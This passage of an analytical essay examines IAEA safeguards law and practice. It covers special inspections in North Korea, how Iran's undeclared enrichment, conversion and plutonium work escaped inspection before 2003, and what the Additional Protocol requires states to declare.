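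Joyner draws the same conclusion. Under Article 22 of Iran's agreement, either side can take an unresolved dispute over interpretation to arbitration, except disputes over findings under Article 19. The Board cannot add to Iran's obligations by announcing what the agreement means.

But Rockwood's argument does not depend on the Board having added anything. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, later practice counts as evidence of what a treaty means if it shows that the parties agree. The decisions of 1991–1995 are good evidence of the views of the IAEA and most governments, but weaker evidence of Iran's. Persbo found no Iranian objection in the General Conference, but Ford (2012) relates in *Iran, Nonproliferation, and the IAEA* that Iranian officials initially argued in 2003 that the IAEA could check only declared material and facilities.

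On balance, the text supports Rockwood and Ford's view that the duty exists. "All" is hard to read as "all that the state reports", particularly since negotiators had rejected almost those words. Joyner is right, however, that the duty does not itself give inspectors access. They still need a procedure to enter an undeclared building, and the agreement's main one is the special inspection.

In Resolution 1737 of 2006, the Security Council ordered Iran to take the steps the IAEA Board had asked for. Ford thinks the Council did much to make up for the tools inspectors lacked. Joyner accepts that the Council can bind Iran, but denies that it can enlarge the powers of the IAEA, a separate organisation. Either way, the order came too late to help inspectors find the enrichment plant at Natanz, which had become public in 2002. Ford records that even after the order, Iran kept another enrichment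 plant, at Fordow, secret until 2009.

### Special inspections and North Korea

Paragraph 73 of the model agreement allows the IAEA to make a special inspection on two grounds. The first is to verify a special report, which a state must send after an unusual event such as a loss of nuclear material. The second applies if the IAEA considers that the state's information and the results of routine inspections are together "not adequate" for it to fulfil its responsibilities. An inspection is special if it exceeds the limit on routine inspections or involves information or places that inspectors cannot normally access.

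Under the procedure in paragraph 77, the IAEA and the state must first consult without delay. The IAEA may then obtain additional access "in agreement with the State". If the state disagrees that the access is necessary, the dispute can go to the Board and then to arbitration. Under paragraph 18, however, the Board can decide that an action by the state is "essential and urgent" for verifying that there has been no diversion, and call on the state to take it immediately, even if arbitration is under way.

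A state that still refuses is in breach, but inspectors cannot force entry. The Board can then report the state to the Security Council under paragraph 19, and the Council decides what to do next.

North Korea was a test of the whole procedure. Its safeguards agreement entered into force in April 1992, and inspectors began checking its initial report that summer. At Yongbyon, North Korea had declared a reactor and a large reprocessing plant, which it called a radiochemical laboratory. It claimed to have separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in one operation, from a few dozen damaged fuel elements.

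The inspectors took plutonium samples and wiped surfaces inside the plant for traces of material. Americium builds up in plutonium after it is separated, so chemists can estimate when the separation took place. Rosenthal and colleagues report that the IAEA's analysis pointed to several separation operations instead of one, so North Korea might have had more plutonium than it had declared. The United States suspected that North Korea had removed up to a full reactor core of fuel in 1989 and reprocessed it. It gave the IAEA satellite images of two structures near the plant that looked like disguised stores for radioactive waste. Samples of the waste would have helped the IAEA work out how much plutonium North Korea had made.

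North Korea refused access and called the structures military sites. Blix formally requested a special inspection, and when North Korea rejected the request, he took the matter to the Board. The governors fell silent when the staff showed them the satellite images, since the IAEA had previously been wary of outside intelligence. On 25 February 1993 the Board declared access to the two sites essential and urgent. North Korea rejected this demand too and threatened to leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found that the IAEA could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted, and reported North Korea to the Security Council.

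The Council called on North Korea to comply, but North Korea did not. The United States then negotiated an agreement with North Korea to freeze the plants at Yongbyon under IAEA supervision, and the special inspection Blix had requested never took place.

Inspectors detected undeclared activity in North Korea under a comprehensive agreement without the Additional Protocol, and Rosenthal and colleagues give the IAEA credit for this. The case is often cited as proof that such an agreement makes detection possible, but it helped that North Korea's declaration was new, that the inspectors were already inside the plant that had done the suspicious work, and that the hidden stores were close by. The inspectors learned from sample results that something was missing from the declaration, and then from American satellites where to look. If North Korea had built a second reprocessing plant in a distant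 valley and never declared the one at Yongbyon, inspectors would have had no discrepancy to pursue.

The IAEA had carried out only one special inspection before it requested one in North Korea, which refused. The earlier inspection took place in Romania in 1992, at the invitation of a new government that wanted to clear up what its predecessor had done.

By 2012 the IAEA had been investigating Iran for almost ten years without invoking special inspections, and commenters on Arms Control Law asked why. It is not known to have invoked them between then and the bombing of June 2025. Instead it relied on negotiation, Iran's temporary acceptance of the Protocol and requests for voluntary cooperation. In 2006 the Board asked Iran for access to individuals, procurement records and certain military workshops. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, acknowledged that these measures went beyond the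 formal requirements of both the safeguards agreement and the Protocol. Joyner took this as an admission that the Board had overstepped its mandate. Voluntary requests do have a practical advantage, because a government can grant one without conceding that it was obliged to.

### A right that depends on suspicion

On paper, the threshold for a special inspection is low. Paragraph 73 requires only that the IAEA consider its information inadequate, even if it has no evidence of a violation and no suspicious building to point to. If Ford is right that a comprehensive agreement never gives inspectors enough information to verify that a state's declaration is complete, the IAEA could request a special inspection in any state without a Protocol, at any time. Persbo thought this power allowed inspectors to "go anywhere, see anything".

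According to Rosenthal and colleagues, governments came to see special inspections as confrontational, and a Director General was expected to bring the Board a compelling case for one. The Board's remark about holding them on rare occasions reinforced this view, although it is unclear whether members expected few violations or wanted special inspections to be a last resort. Even milder proposals made governments nervous. When a group of experts recommended stronger measures in 1993, Germany worried that the IAEA would look like an international police force, and India spoke of "police on the prowl".

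Asking for a special inspection therefore amounts to an accusation. A government can accept a routine visit without embarrassment because it implies no suspicion, and inspectors lose nothing if they find everything in order. If a special inspection found nothing, the Director General would be embarrassed and the next request would be harder to make. He thus has good reason to wait for strong evidence, which may never emerge if a site is well hidden.

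Finding a hidden site this way requires four steps to succeed in turn. Someone must become suspicious, then connect the suspicion to a place. The Director General and, if the state resists, the Board must decide to act. Then the state must let inspectors in before it has removed the evidence. If, for illustration, each step succeeds half the time, the chance of finding the site is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Even if the Director General and the Board always acted, the chance would rise only to 12.5%. If nobody suspects the site, the chance is zero, no matter how firm the IAEA's legal right is.

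Establishing that the agreement covers "all" nuclear material, including undeclared material, would not have been enough to expose Iran's hidden sites. Some critics concede that the IAEA may follow up signs of undeclared material but deny that it may go looking for them. Rockwood replies that people who do not look are unlikely to find anything, and she recalls Blix's story of a man who searched for his key under a street lamp because it was easier to look there. Her argument is stronger than theirs. But special inspections are for following up signs, and the IAEA has few ways under the agreement to find those signs outside declared plants.

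Other governments often know more than the IAEA, but what they know may be of little use to an inspector. Before the Gulf War, at least one IAEA member state suspected the Iraqi site at Al Tarmiya. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have acted on a tip about it then without much stronger evidence. The suspicion was also partly wrong. The first inspectors to go there after the war were looking for centrifuges, but the plant used electromagnetic separation. Meanwhile, governments were tracking and intercepting purchases for Iraq's secret centrifuge programme. They did not pass this evidence to the IAEA, perhaps because it showed what Iraq was buying but not where the machines were going.

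## How Iran's hidden nuclear work escaped inspection before 2003

In September 2002 the IAEA had ten Iranian facilities under safeguards. By June 2003 its list of Iranian facilities had grown to fifteen. Two of the additions were enrichment plants at Natanz, and a third was a laboratory in Tehran that held uranium Iran had imported twelve years earlier without reporting it. The other two, a reactor and a fuel plant, were only planned.

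Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, reported his inspectors' findings to the Board in June, August and November 2003. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2005) reprints all three reports. Many of the dates and quantities in them come from Iranian officials, who changed their account several times that year. The November report is the fullest, but inspectors had not yet confirmed everything in it.

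### Goodwill visits in the 1990s

The IAEA had reasons to question Iran's nuclear activities well before 2002. In May 1991 Hibbs reported that Iranian nuclear officials had met secretly with Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani centrifuge specialist. Several governments also told the IAEA about possible undeclared work. Iran responded with apparent openness. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, Iran invited the IAEA in 1991 to visit any location in the country. Inspectors made four such visits before Natanz became an issue, but arranged each one with Iran in advance, which greatly limited what they were likely to find.

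From 7 to 12 February 1992, four IAEA officials, led by the head of the safeguards department, reviewed work at research centres in Tehran, Esfahan and Karaj. They also visited a uranium exploration site and a building under construction in the mountains north of Tehran, near Mo'allem Kalayeh. Iran accepted every site they chose. They found the activities there consistent with peaceful use, but said this conclusion applied only to those sites at the time of the visit.

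Others described the result less carefully. In June 1992 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation wrote that the mission had found no evidence that Iran's nuclear installations and programmes were not peaceful. At his request, the IAEA circulated his letter in *Communication Received from the Islamic Republic of Iran* (1992), but it attached its own press release and drew members' attention to the paragraph that set out the finding's limits. Hansard (1992) records that in November a British minister, asked in Parliament about Mo'allem Kalayeh, said the team had found nothing inconsistent with peaceful use.

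The limits mattered a great deal because the February 1992 team visited the Tehran Nuclear Research Centre at about the time undeclared work was under way there. By Iran's later account, chemists at the centre made undeclared uranium compounds between 1987 and 1993 and separated plutonium between 1988 and 1992.

Inspectors did learn of some unreported work in the 1990s. In 1993, Iran told the visiting head of safeguards about two laboratories at Esfahan, for uranium chemistry and fuel fabrication, whose construction it had commissioned in 1981 and 1984. It formally reported them only in 1998, after lengthy discussions with the IAEA, which still did not cite Iran for a breach. The IAEA had made no finding of noncompliance by early 2002 either, though Hibbs writes that a former safeguards director later claimed its staff suspected by then that Iran had been out of compliance for about five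 years.

Whether Iran was breaking its safeguards agreement by keeping an activity secret depended mostly on whether the activity involved nuclear material and when that material arrived.

| Activity | Dates | Nuclear material | Did Iran have to report it at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy water plant, Arak | Under construction in 2002–2003 | None | No |
| Making centrifuge parts, Kalaye Electric Company, Tehran | 1997–2002 | None | No |
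| Two enrichment plants, Natanz | Under construction until 2003 | None before June 2003 | Not until 180 days before the material was due |
| Import of uranium compounds | 1991 | About 1.8 tonnes | Yes |
| Uranium conversion experiments, Tehran and Esfahan | 1981–1993 | Kilogram quantities | Yes |
| Plutonium separation, Tehran | 1988–1992 | About 7 kg of uranium dioxide | Yes |
| Centrifuge tests with uranium gas, Kalaye Electric Company | 1999–2002 | 1.9 kg of uranium hexafluoride | Yes |
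| Laser enrichment, Tehran and Lashkar Ab'ad | 1999–2003 | 30 kg of uranium metal | Yes |

### Centrifuge parts and heavy water

A workshop that makes metal parts for centrifuges contains no nuclear material. ElBaradei therefore wrote in June 2003 that Iran had not been required to declare its workshop at the Kalaye Electric Company.

The same rule covered a large part of the enrichment programme. Iran decided to develop centrifuges in 1985 and received drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987. Over the following decade it obtained about 2,000 components from abroad, but the centrifuges kept crashing, which its engineers blamed on poor parts. In 1997 they moved the work to Kalaye Electric, where they learned to make every component themselves. They first ran a centrifuge with gas in 1998, using xenon, which is inert. They did not put uranium into one until 1999. On this account,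 Iran worked on centrifuges for about fourteen years before the work itself involved anything it had to report.

The heavy water plant at Arak was outside the agreement for the same reason. Heavy water is not nuclear material, so a state does not have to declare a plant that makes it. Yet heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium, absorbs so few neutrons that a reactor filled with it can run on natural uranium. The reactor's owner can therefore make plutonium without enriching uranium first.

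Iranian scientists produced heavy water in a laboratory at Esfahan in the mid-1980s, and in the mid-1990s Iran decided to build a reactor that would use it. When inspectors asked about the Arak plant in February 2003, officials described it as a fallback from the 1980s in case enrichment failed, and said they were not sure they would finish it. In May they told the IAEA that they would build a 40-megawatt heavy water research reactor at the same site.

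Iranian officials said the reactor was for medical and industrial isotopes. Producing isotopes would require hot cells, the shielded rooms in which operators handle radioactive material by remote control, but inspectors noticed that the drawings showed none. Press reports meanwhile described Iranian attempts to buy manipulators and thick leaded windows of the kind hot cells need. In October Iran acknowledged that it planned two hot cells for the project, but said it had not designed them yet because it did not know what equipment it could get.

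Because safeguards are tied to nuclear material, inspectors arrive late. By the time uranium enters the first centrifuge, the state already has the design, the suppliers and the trained staff. There is a case for this limit, since a rule that covered every workshop able to make a centrifuge rotor would reach deep into ordinary industry.

### Natanz and the 180-day rule

Iran was building two enrichment plants at Natanz: a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and a commercial plant for more than 50,000. Both were plainly nuclear facilities, so the only question was when Iran had to send the IAEA design information about them.

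Article 42 of Iran's safeguards agreement, which the IAEA published in 1974, requires Iran to provide design information "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced into a new facility". It leaves the exact deadline to the Subsidiary Arrangements. Code 3.1 of Iran's 1976 Subsidiary Arrangements, as Ford quotes it, set the deadline at "normally no later than 180 days" before the facility was due to receive nuclear material. A large plant takes years to build, so inspectors might first hear of it when it was almost finished.

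After Iraq, the Board tried to close this gap by asking states in 1992 to accept a revised Code 3.1. Under the revision, states send preliminary design information as soon as they decide to build a facility or authorise its construction, then add detail as design, construction and commissioning proceed. The Board could only ask, because Article 39 allows changes to the Subsidiary Arrangements only by agreement between the state and the IAEA. Iran kept the old text until 26 February 2003, when it accepted the revision in a letter sent four days after ElBaradei finished his first visit to Natanz.

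Iran can therefore argue that it had no duty to report Natanz earlier, and the dates mostly support it. Iran fed uranium into the first centrifuge at the pilot plant on 25 June 2003, so the report was due 180 days before that, on 27 December 2002, four months after the site became public in August. Iran declared the plant during ElBaradei's visit on 21–22 February 2003, eight weeks late by this count. But the visit was originally planned for October, when a declaration would have been on time. The commercial plant was not due to receive centrifuges, let alone uranium, until early 2005, so under the old rule Iran could have waited until at least mid-2004 to declare it. ElBaradei did not list Natanz among Iran's failures in any of his three reports.

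The phrase "as early as possible" weakens the argument. On a natural reading, it made 180 days the last acceptable date rather than the recommended one. By February 2003 Iran had installed more than 100 centrifuge casings in the pilot plant, and it had no obvious technical reason to wait. Still, the IAEA had agreed to a rule that a state could satisfy while saying nothing for years.

Iran did declare its uranium conversion plant at Esfahan early. It sent design information in July 2000, about a year after construction began and more than three years before it expected to start the first production line. Inspectors visited regularly from then on. But the declaration was misleading about an important point, where the uranium would be enriched. Iran said the plant would make uranium hexafluoride for enrichment abroad, and acknowledged only after declaring Natanz that it meant to enrich the gas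 at home. Inspectors at Esfahan could compare the equipment with the drawings, but they could not check where Iran would send uranium hexafluoride it had not yet made.

If Iran had accepted the revised code in 1992, it would have had to tell the IAEA about Natanz once it decided to build there. It made that decision some time between 1997 and 2002, so the report would have been due by 2002 at the latest, and probably earlier. Failing to report would have been a breach, but inspectors would still not have known where to look, and Iran was already hiding imported uranium that it had to report under the rules it did accept. The revision helps most with states that comply. If a state doesn't, the revision makes the violation easier to prove once someone has found the facility.

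The code remained in dispute. In March 2007 Iran announced that it had suspended the revised text, which its parliament had never ratified, and that only the 1976 version applied. It later cited this to defend its silence about Fordow. The IAEA holds that neither side can change the arrangements alone. Ford points out that Iran considers itself bound by the 1976 version, which the two sides adopted the same way as the revision. He also reports Joyner's reply that Subsidiary Arrangements are not treaties and that the parties never meant them to be legally binding.

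Article 39 supports the IAEA's position because it provides for changes by agreement and contains no procedure for suspension. Joyner's reply also goes too far. If the arrangements did not bind Iran at all, the 180-day limit would not bind it either, and Iran would only have to report "as early as possible".

### The uranium of 1991

In 1991 Iran imported 1,005 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. The shipment also included 402 kg of uranium tetrafluoride, which can be made into either that gas or uranium metal, and just over 400 kg of uranium dioxide, the usual material of reactor fuel. Iran acknowledged the shipment only in February 2003, after the supplier country had confirmed it in response to repeated IAEA enquiries. The IAEA's practice of matching one country's exports against another's imports did not help while neither country would confirm the transfer.

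The shipment was small by the IAEA's standard. Excluding the fluorine and oxygen, it contained about 1,340 kg of uranium, or 13% of the ten tonnes the agency counts as a significant quantity of natural uranium. Only about 9.5 kg of the shipment's uranium was uranium-235. A significant quantity of high-enriched uranium contains 25 kg of that isotope, so even a perfect enrichment plant could not have extracted enough for one bomb.

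The shipment was ample for research. Iran used 1.9 kg of the gas, about 0.2% of its supply, to test centrifuges at Kalaye Electric. In June 2003, ElBaradei noted that the total amount was "not insignificant" for a state's ability to do nuclear research and development. The IAEA had based its inspection goals on the amounts needed for a weapon, but a state can learn to enrich uranium with far less.

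Iran replied that it had not needed to report the import because the total was below one effective kilogram. The shipment was only 0.13 effective kilograms, but that threshold comes from Article 95, which covers advance notice of larger shipments. Under Article 34(c), the full controls apply to any amount of imported uranium of this purity, and they require a report of every inventory change. The IAEA rejected Iran's reading for this reason, and the text is hard to interpret differently.

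Iran also had a lawful option under Article 37, which lets a state ask the IAEA to exempt up to ten tonnes of natural uranium from safeguards. Iran had used this procedure in 1978 for 70 kg of depleted uranium compounds (depleted uranium contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium). A request in 1991 would have limited the paperwork, but the IAEA would have known that Iran possessed a tonne of centrifuge feed.

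Iran stored most of the material at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories in Tehran, which it did not declare until 2003. Even if Iran had declared everything, the laboratories held so little uranium that they would have qualified for at most one routine inspection a year.

### Experiments on a campus under inspection

Iran did much of its undeclared work at the Tehran Nuclear Research Centre, where the IAEA routinely inspected the Tehran Research Reactor. Some of the work used that reactor. Iraq had also hidden work at an inspected site, Al Tuwaitha.

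Between 1988 and 1992, in connection with a project to make radioactive isotopes of molybdenum, iodine and xenon, Iranian scientists put about 7 kg of depleted uranium dioxide into the reactor in capsules, typically for two weeks at a time. They then processed 3 kg of the irradiated material in shielded glove boxes in a nearby building and separated a small amount of plutonium. Iran said the purpose was to learn about the fuel cycle and gain experience in reprocessing chemistry. The experiment could not have supplied a weapon, because the 3 kg of oxide weighed less than the 8 kg of plutonium in a significant quantity, but it could teach a team how to make the material for one. The accounts of the reactor's declared fuel would not have revealed the experiment.

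The uranium in the capsules came from the depleted material that the IAEA had exempted in 1978. When Iran brought this material back under safeguards in 1998, it reported 13.1 kg out of 50 kg of depleted dioxide and 5.2 kg out of 20 kg of depleted oxide as lost in processing. It also declared a loss of 45 kg out of 85 kg of natural concentrate, taken from 531 tonnes it had imported in 1982 and reported eight years later. Iran had used some of the "lost" uranium in the plutonium experiments and to make uranium tetrafluoride.

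These were false entries in records that the IAEA held. Losing half of an experiment's feed looks suspicious, but the write-offs totaled only 63 kg, less than 1% of a significant quantity. Inspectors with limited time would be unlikely to start there.

Iran also used imported uranium to practise conversion, the chemistry that turns ore concentrate into metal or the gas used in centrifuges. Between 1981 and 1993 it made practically every important compound in kilogram quantities in Tehran and Esfahan. Later, in 113 experiments, it turned most of the uranium tetrafluoride it had imported in 1991 into metal. Iran's declared and planned reactors did not need uranium metal as fuel, so inspectors kept asking what it was for. Officials first cited radiation shielding and reactor types they had once considered. In October 2003 they admitted that they had also wanted the metal for laser enrichment.

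### Kalaye Electric and Lashkar Ab'ad

Iran did not have to declare the Kalaye Electric workshop as long as engineers there only made and spun centrifuges. In 1999 they began to feed in uranium hexafluoride, and by 2002 they had enriched some of it to 1.2%, up from the natural 0.7%. Iran's safeguards agreement counts an isotope separation plant of any size as a facility, so Iran now had to declare both the workshop and the gas. The change would not have been visible from the street. Iran dismantled the test rig at the end of 2002, after Natanz had become public and before inspectors came.

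Iran's laser programme was older and more scattered. From 1975, Iran signed contracts for laser work with suppliers in four countries. In the method it pursued furthest, operators heat uranium metal into vapour, then light it with lasers tuned to a colour that uranium-235 atoms absorb and uranium-238 atoms do not. The excited atoms lose an electron, and an electric field draws them to a collector. Under a 1991 contract, Iran received two laboratories and 50 kg of uranium metal. The equipment enriched milligrams of uranium to 3% and slightly above.

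Iran used 8 kg of the metal in Tehran and then moved the equipment to a pilot plant it had set up in 2000 at Lashkar Ab'ad, north-west of the capital. It used another 22 kg there between October 2002 and January 2003, while the IAEA was waiting for its visit to Natanz. In May 2003, when the IAEA first asked about the site, Iran took the equipment apart and sent it to a warehouse in Karaj.

Inspectors had no routine access to either place, and the first hint that these sites mattered came from press reports and other public sources.

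### How inspectors found the undeclared work

Hibbs credits intelligence agencies with finding Natanz, and member states briefed the IAEA about it in 2002. An Iranian exile group made the site public that August. In September, ElBaradei asked Gholamreza Aghazadeh, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, about the site while he was in Vienna for the General Conference. Aghazadeh gave an explanation in his speech there, announcing plans for 6,000 megawatts of nuclear power and saying that this would require work on the fuel cycle. He also claimed that Iran had submitted all its nuclear activities to IAEA supervision. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that he gave the same assurance in Tehran in February 2003, at a press conference with ElBaradei beside him.

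During that visit, inspectors asked about Kalaye Electric. Iranian officials admitted that the workshop had made centrifuge parts, but insisted that nobody had used nuclear material there or anywhere else in the enrichment programme. They said engineers had perfected the machines using computer simulations and information from open sources.

The IAEA asked to see the workshop and take environmental samples. Because the workshop was not a declared facility, the agency appealed to Iran's stated policy of transparency. Iran at first refused, saying that only a state with an Additional Protocol in force had to accept such visits and sampling. In March it let inspectors into part of the site but kept one building closed, claiming that it was used for storage and that nobody had the keys. In May it showed them the whole site but still allowed no samples. When inspectors took samples in August,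 they saw that Iran had considerably modified the premises since their first visit. Iranian officials said they were turning a storage facility into a laboratory.

By then other evidence was accumulating. Much of it came from ordinary safeguards work on things that Iran had only just declared.

Inspectors took baseline samples at the Natanz pilot plant before any uranium was due to arrive, as they do at any new plant, to compare with later results. They wipe surfaces for microscopic particles, and a laboratory measures the proportions of uranium isotopes in them. The baseline samples should have been clean, but they contained particles of high-enriched uranium, and further analysis revealed more than one type. Iran had declared no such material. In August it blamed contamination on centrifuge parts bought abroad, which was hard to reconcile with its earlier claim that the programme was homegrown.

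At the Tehran laboratories, an inspector noticed in March that one of the small uranium hexafluoride cylinders from 1991 was lighter than declared, and 1.9 kg of gas was missing. Iran said the valves had leaked, and later added that the storage room reached 55°C in summer. The IAEA's technical staff did not accept this explanation. In July, chemical analysis found depleted uranium in a sample of uranium tetrafluoride that should have contained only natural uranium. Iran had denied making any tetrafluoride, but a month later it acknowledged some laboratory experiments.

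The IAEA also sent centrifuge specialists, who recognised the machines at Natanz as an early European design. They judged that nobody could have reached that stage through simulations and published papers without testing the process with uranium gas. At a meeting in August, Iran changed the start date it gave for its programme from 1997 to 1985 and disclosed the foreign drawings and components, but it still denied testing centrifuges with uranium.

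Some leads produced no evidence of enrichment. Inspectors saw mainly agricultural research at Ramandeh, near Lashkar Ab'ad. They also saw no sign of enrichment at three locations in a western Tehran industrial complex that press reports had linked to it. During the August visit to Lashkar Ab'ad, they found lasers but no enrichment, because Iran had already removed the enrichment equipment.

On 12 September the Board set a deadline of the end of October. It decided that full cooperation was "essential and urgent", the Article 18 wording it had used against North Korea ten years earlier. It also demanded unrestricted access to any location the IAEA considered necessary. Four days later the IAEA gave Iran the results from Kalaye Electric. Despite the renovation, the samples contained particles of low-enriched and high-enriched uranium that did not match anything in Iran's declared inventory.

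The renovation may have removed some traces, and the IAEA could not determine from the samples alone who had enriched the uranium. Some of the particles could have come from parts contaminated abroad, and in November the IAEA was still investigating their origin. But Iran now had to explain enriched uranium at a site where it claimed there had never been any nuclear material. In a letter dated 21 October, it admitted the centrifuge tests, the laser programme and the plutonium separation. It then explained that the 1.9 kg of gas had been used in the centrifuges and had not leaked through the valves.

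Even then, Iran admitted its work only gradually. In early October, officials told inspectors that they had scrapped all the centrifuges from Kalaye Electric. At the end of the month, they showed inspectors the centrifuges, which had been in storage elsewhere in Tehran.

It is hard to tell how far Iran's admissions were due to the samples and how far to pressure. They came shortly before the Board's deadline, on the same day as Iran's agreement with the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany. Hibbs writes that Iran wanted to avoid a finding of non-compliance and a report to the Security Council. The evidence probably mattered because it contradicted particular statements and showed Iran that inspectors would keep finding more, which made denial harder to sustain. The process also depended on Iran's consent at a crucial point. If Iran had kept refusing access to Kalaye Electric,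 the IAEA's remaining option under the agreement would have been a special inspection, which was difficult to demand.

### The findings of November 2003

ElBaradei concluded in November that Iran had breached its agreement many times over an extended period by failing to report nuclear material, how it used that material, and the facilities where it processed and stored it. He listed the centrifuge tests and the enriched uranium they produced, the imported metal and the laser experiments, the conversion work, and the irradiated targets and the plutonium separated from them. He had already reported the 1991 import in June. He also counted concealment as a failure, since Article 3 obliges Iran to cooperate, and wrote that Iran had continued its policy of concealment until October.

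ElBaradei was more cautious about Iran's motives. Most of the breaches involved small quantities of nuclear material, but they concerned enrichment and reprocessing, the most sensitive parts of the fuel cycle. He reported "no evidence" to date that the undeclared material and activities were related to a nuclear weapons programme, but added that, given the past concealment, the IAEA would need time before it could conclude that the programme was exclusively peaceful. Inspectors had by then worked for nine months, mostly to establish what had happened.

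Iran agreed to submit the missing reports and present the material for inspection. In his October 2003 letter, Aghazadeh also asked the IAEA to consider why Iran had been reluctant to disclose its past work. He said Iran had feared that "illegal sanctions" would expand and prevent it from exercising its right to peaceful nuclear technology under Article IV of the NPT.

The fear had some basis. One supplier of laser equipment could not get export licences, so Iran received only part of its order. A report to the IAEA might not have stayed private either. The agreement protects confidential information, but it lets the IAEA pass specific information to the Board, where governments hostile to the programme have seats. The fear could explain why Iran hid its suppliers and what it wanted to buy. It explains less well why Iran wrote off uranium it was using, or blamed leaking valves after the IAEA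 already knew about the cylinders. The agreement also has no exception for a state that expects sanctions.

ElBaradei released the report to member states on 10 November. The same day, Iran's ambassador gave him a letter accepting the Additional Protocol and announced that Iran was suspending enrichment and reprocessing, according to the IAEA's *Iran to Sign Additional Protocol and Suspend Uranium Enrichment and Reprocessing* (2003). ElBaradei welcomed both decisions. He had written in the report that he could not verify Iran's programme properly without the Protocol, and that even with it, Iran would have to be fully open.

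## What the Additional Protocol adds

The Additional Protocol, which Iran accepted in November 2003, gives the IAEA more information about a state and lets inspectors visit more places. Much of the new information concerns work that involves no nuclear material, which Iran had not previously had to report.

### Programme 93+2

The Additional Protocol grew out of a review that IAEA staff began in 1993, after the discoveries in Iraq and North Korea. They called it Programme 93+2 and hoped to finish it within two years, in time for the 1995 NPT conference. They sorted their proposals by the legal authority each one needed. Under existing agreements, the IAEA could take environmental samples wherever inspectors had access, and could study satellite images and public sources. The Board approved a group of such measures in June 1995. The IAEA accepted that other measures, such as visits to workshops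 that held no uranium, required additional legal authority.

In June 1996 the staff submitted a draft protocol to the Board. Committee 24, a committee of member states, negotiated the text, and the Board approved the model at a special session on 15 May 1997, according to the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004). States with comprehensive agreements must include all of the model's measures in their protocols, according to the foreword in Veritas' *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)*.

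In Iran in 2003, inspectors took swipe samples at the newly declared Natanz pilot plant under the first group of measures. They needed the second group, which the Additional Protocol provides, or a special inspection to have the right to sample the undeclared Kalaye Electric workshop.

### What a state has to declare

A state sends its first declaration within 180 days of the Protocol's entry into force and updates it by 15 May each year. Article 2 sets out what the declaration covers.

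Under Article 2.a.(i), the state must describe its research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle, even when it involves no nuclear material. The guidelines cite centrifuges as an example of equipment that engineers can develop to an advanced level without nuclear material. The state need not provide technical details, but it must name the organisation, give an address precise enough for a visit, and explain the aim of the work and how far it has progressed. A model entry for the imaginary country of Ruritania reports a feasibility study on enriching uranium with two commercially available lasers, at a stage when nothing has been built.

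The Protocol exempts basic scientific research. To distinguish it from research that a state must declare, the IAEA suggests asking whether the work would have a direct application if it succeeded, and whether that application would help develop a fuel-cycle process. Computer simulations can meet both criteria. In February 2003 Iranian officials falsely claimed that their engineers had perfected centrifuges by simulation, without using uranium. Even if the claim had been true, the Protocol would have required Iran to declare the simulation work.

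Under the Additional Protocol, states also don't have to report research on recovering medical isotopes from irradiated targets, although much of the chemistry resembles reprocessing. Iran's plutonium experiments were connected to an isotope project. Iran had to report them under its safeguards agreement anyway because they used uranium, but a team that practised the same chemistry on non-nuclear material could stay within the exemption. For private research that it neither funds nor authorises, a state need only make "every reasonable effort" to report work on enrichment, reprocessing and certain kinds of waste.

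For each site with declared nuclear material, the state must supply a map and describe every building, including its use and, if that is not obvious, its contents (Article 2.a.(iii)). Under this rule, Iraq would have had to account for the laboratories at Al Tuwaitha that inspectors had never entered. The state draws the site boundary and could draw it narrowly to leave buildings out. The Protocol limits this by requiring the state to include certain associated buildings, such as hot cells and waste stores. The IAEA may also ask about places outside the boundary that seem to support the site's activities.

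Article 2.a.(iv) requires the state to report the scale of operations at each location that carries out any of fifteen listed manufacturing activities. These include making centrifuge rotor tubes (the thin-walled cylinders that spin), assembling centrifuges, building laser enrichment systems, producing heavy water and constructing hot cells. Making centrifuge bearings is not on the list, so the state does not have to report a workshop that makes only bearings under this article.

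The state also reports its uranium mines and ore-processing plants, with their capacity and output, and large stocks of uranium too impure for the full controls. Iraq would have had to report its secret concentrate from Al Qaim under this rule. The state must also say where any material the IAEA has exempted from safeguards is kept and what it is for. It reports exports of listed nuclear equipment every quarter, and the importing state must confirm those reports if the IAEA asks. It also sends the IAEA its general plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years, once its authorities have approved them.

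### Checking the answers against one another

Most of these entries are easy to falsify individually. They are useful because the IAEA compares them with one another and with its other information.

Suppose a state declares a workshop that makes 2,000 rotor tubes a year and an enrichment plant that installs 500 centrifuges a year, each with one tube. Even if half the tubes are defective, 500 a year are unaccounted for. Or suppose its mines yield 100 tonnes of uranium a year, of which 60 tonnes go to a declared conversion plant and 20 tonnes to a growing stockpile. The other 20 tonnes, equal to two significant quantities, are unaccounted for. These estimates are much rougher than the material balance at a fuel plant, and the Protocol does not require detailed accounts from mines. But they cover ore and machinery, whereas ordinary safeguards accounting starts only when uranium is pure enough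 for fuel or enrichment.

Other sources can expose omissions in a state's declarations. A satellite image may show a building that is missing from the site map, or activity at a mine that the state has listed as closed. An exporter may report shipping equipment to an address that the importer has never mentioned. A scientist may publish on a project that the research declaration leaves out. The IAEA acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and collected nearly 1,000 samples in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The images average about fifteen for each of the 191 states where the agency worked, so analysts still have to decide where to look.

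Trade data are least useful for detecting smuggling, because only states with an Additional Protocol must submit quarterly export reports, and those states can report only the sales they know about. Iran's foreign intermediary would not have told any government what he had supplied.

### How inspectors get in

Visits under the Protocol are called complementary access. The IAEA is not allowed to use them to verify the declarations mechanically or systematically. It needs a particular reason to visit some places but not others.

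| Place | Ground for a visit | What inspectors may do |
|---|---|---|
| Any building on a site with declared nuclear material | Checking that nothing there is undeclared | Look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, apply seals |
| Declared mines, ore plants, and stores of impure or exempted material | The same | As above except seals, and also count and measure material and examine records |
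| Closed-down nuclear plants | Confirming that the plant is closed | The same as for a building on a site |
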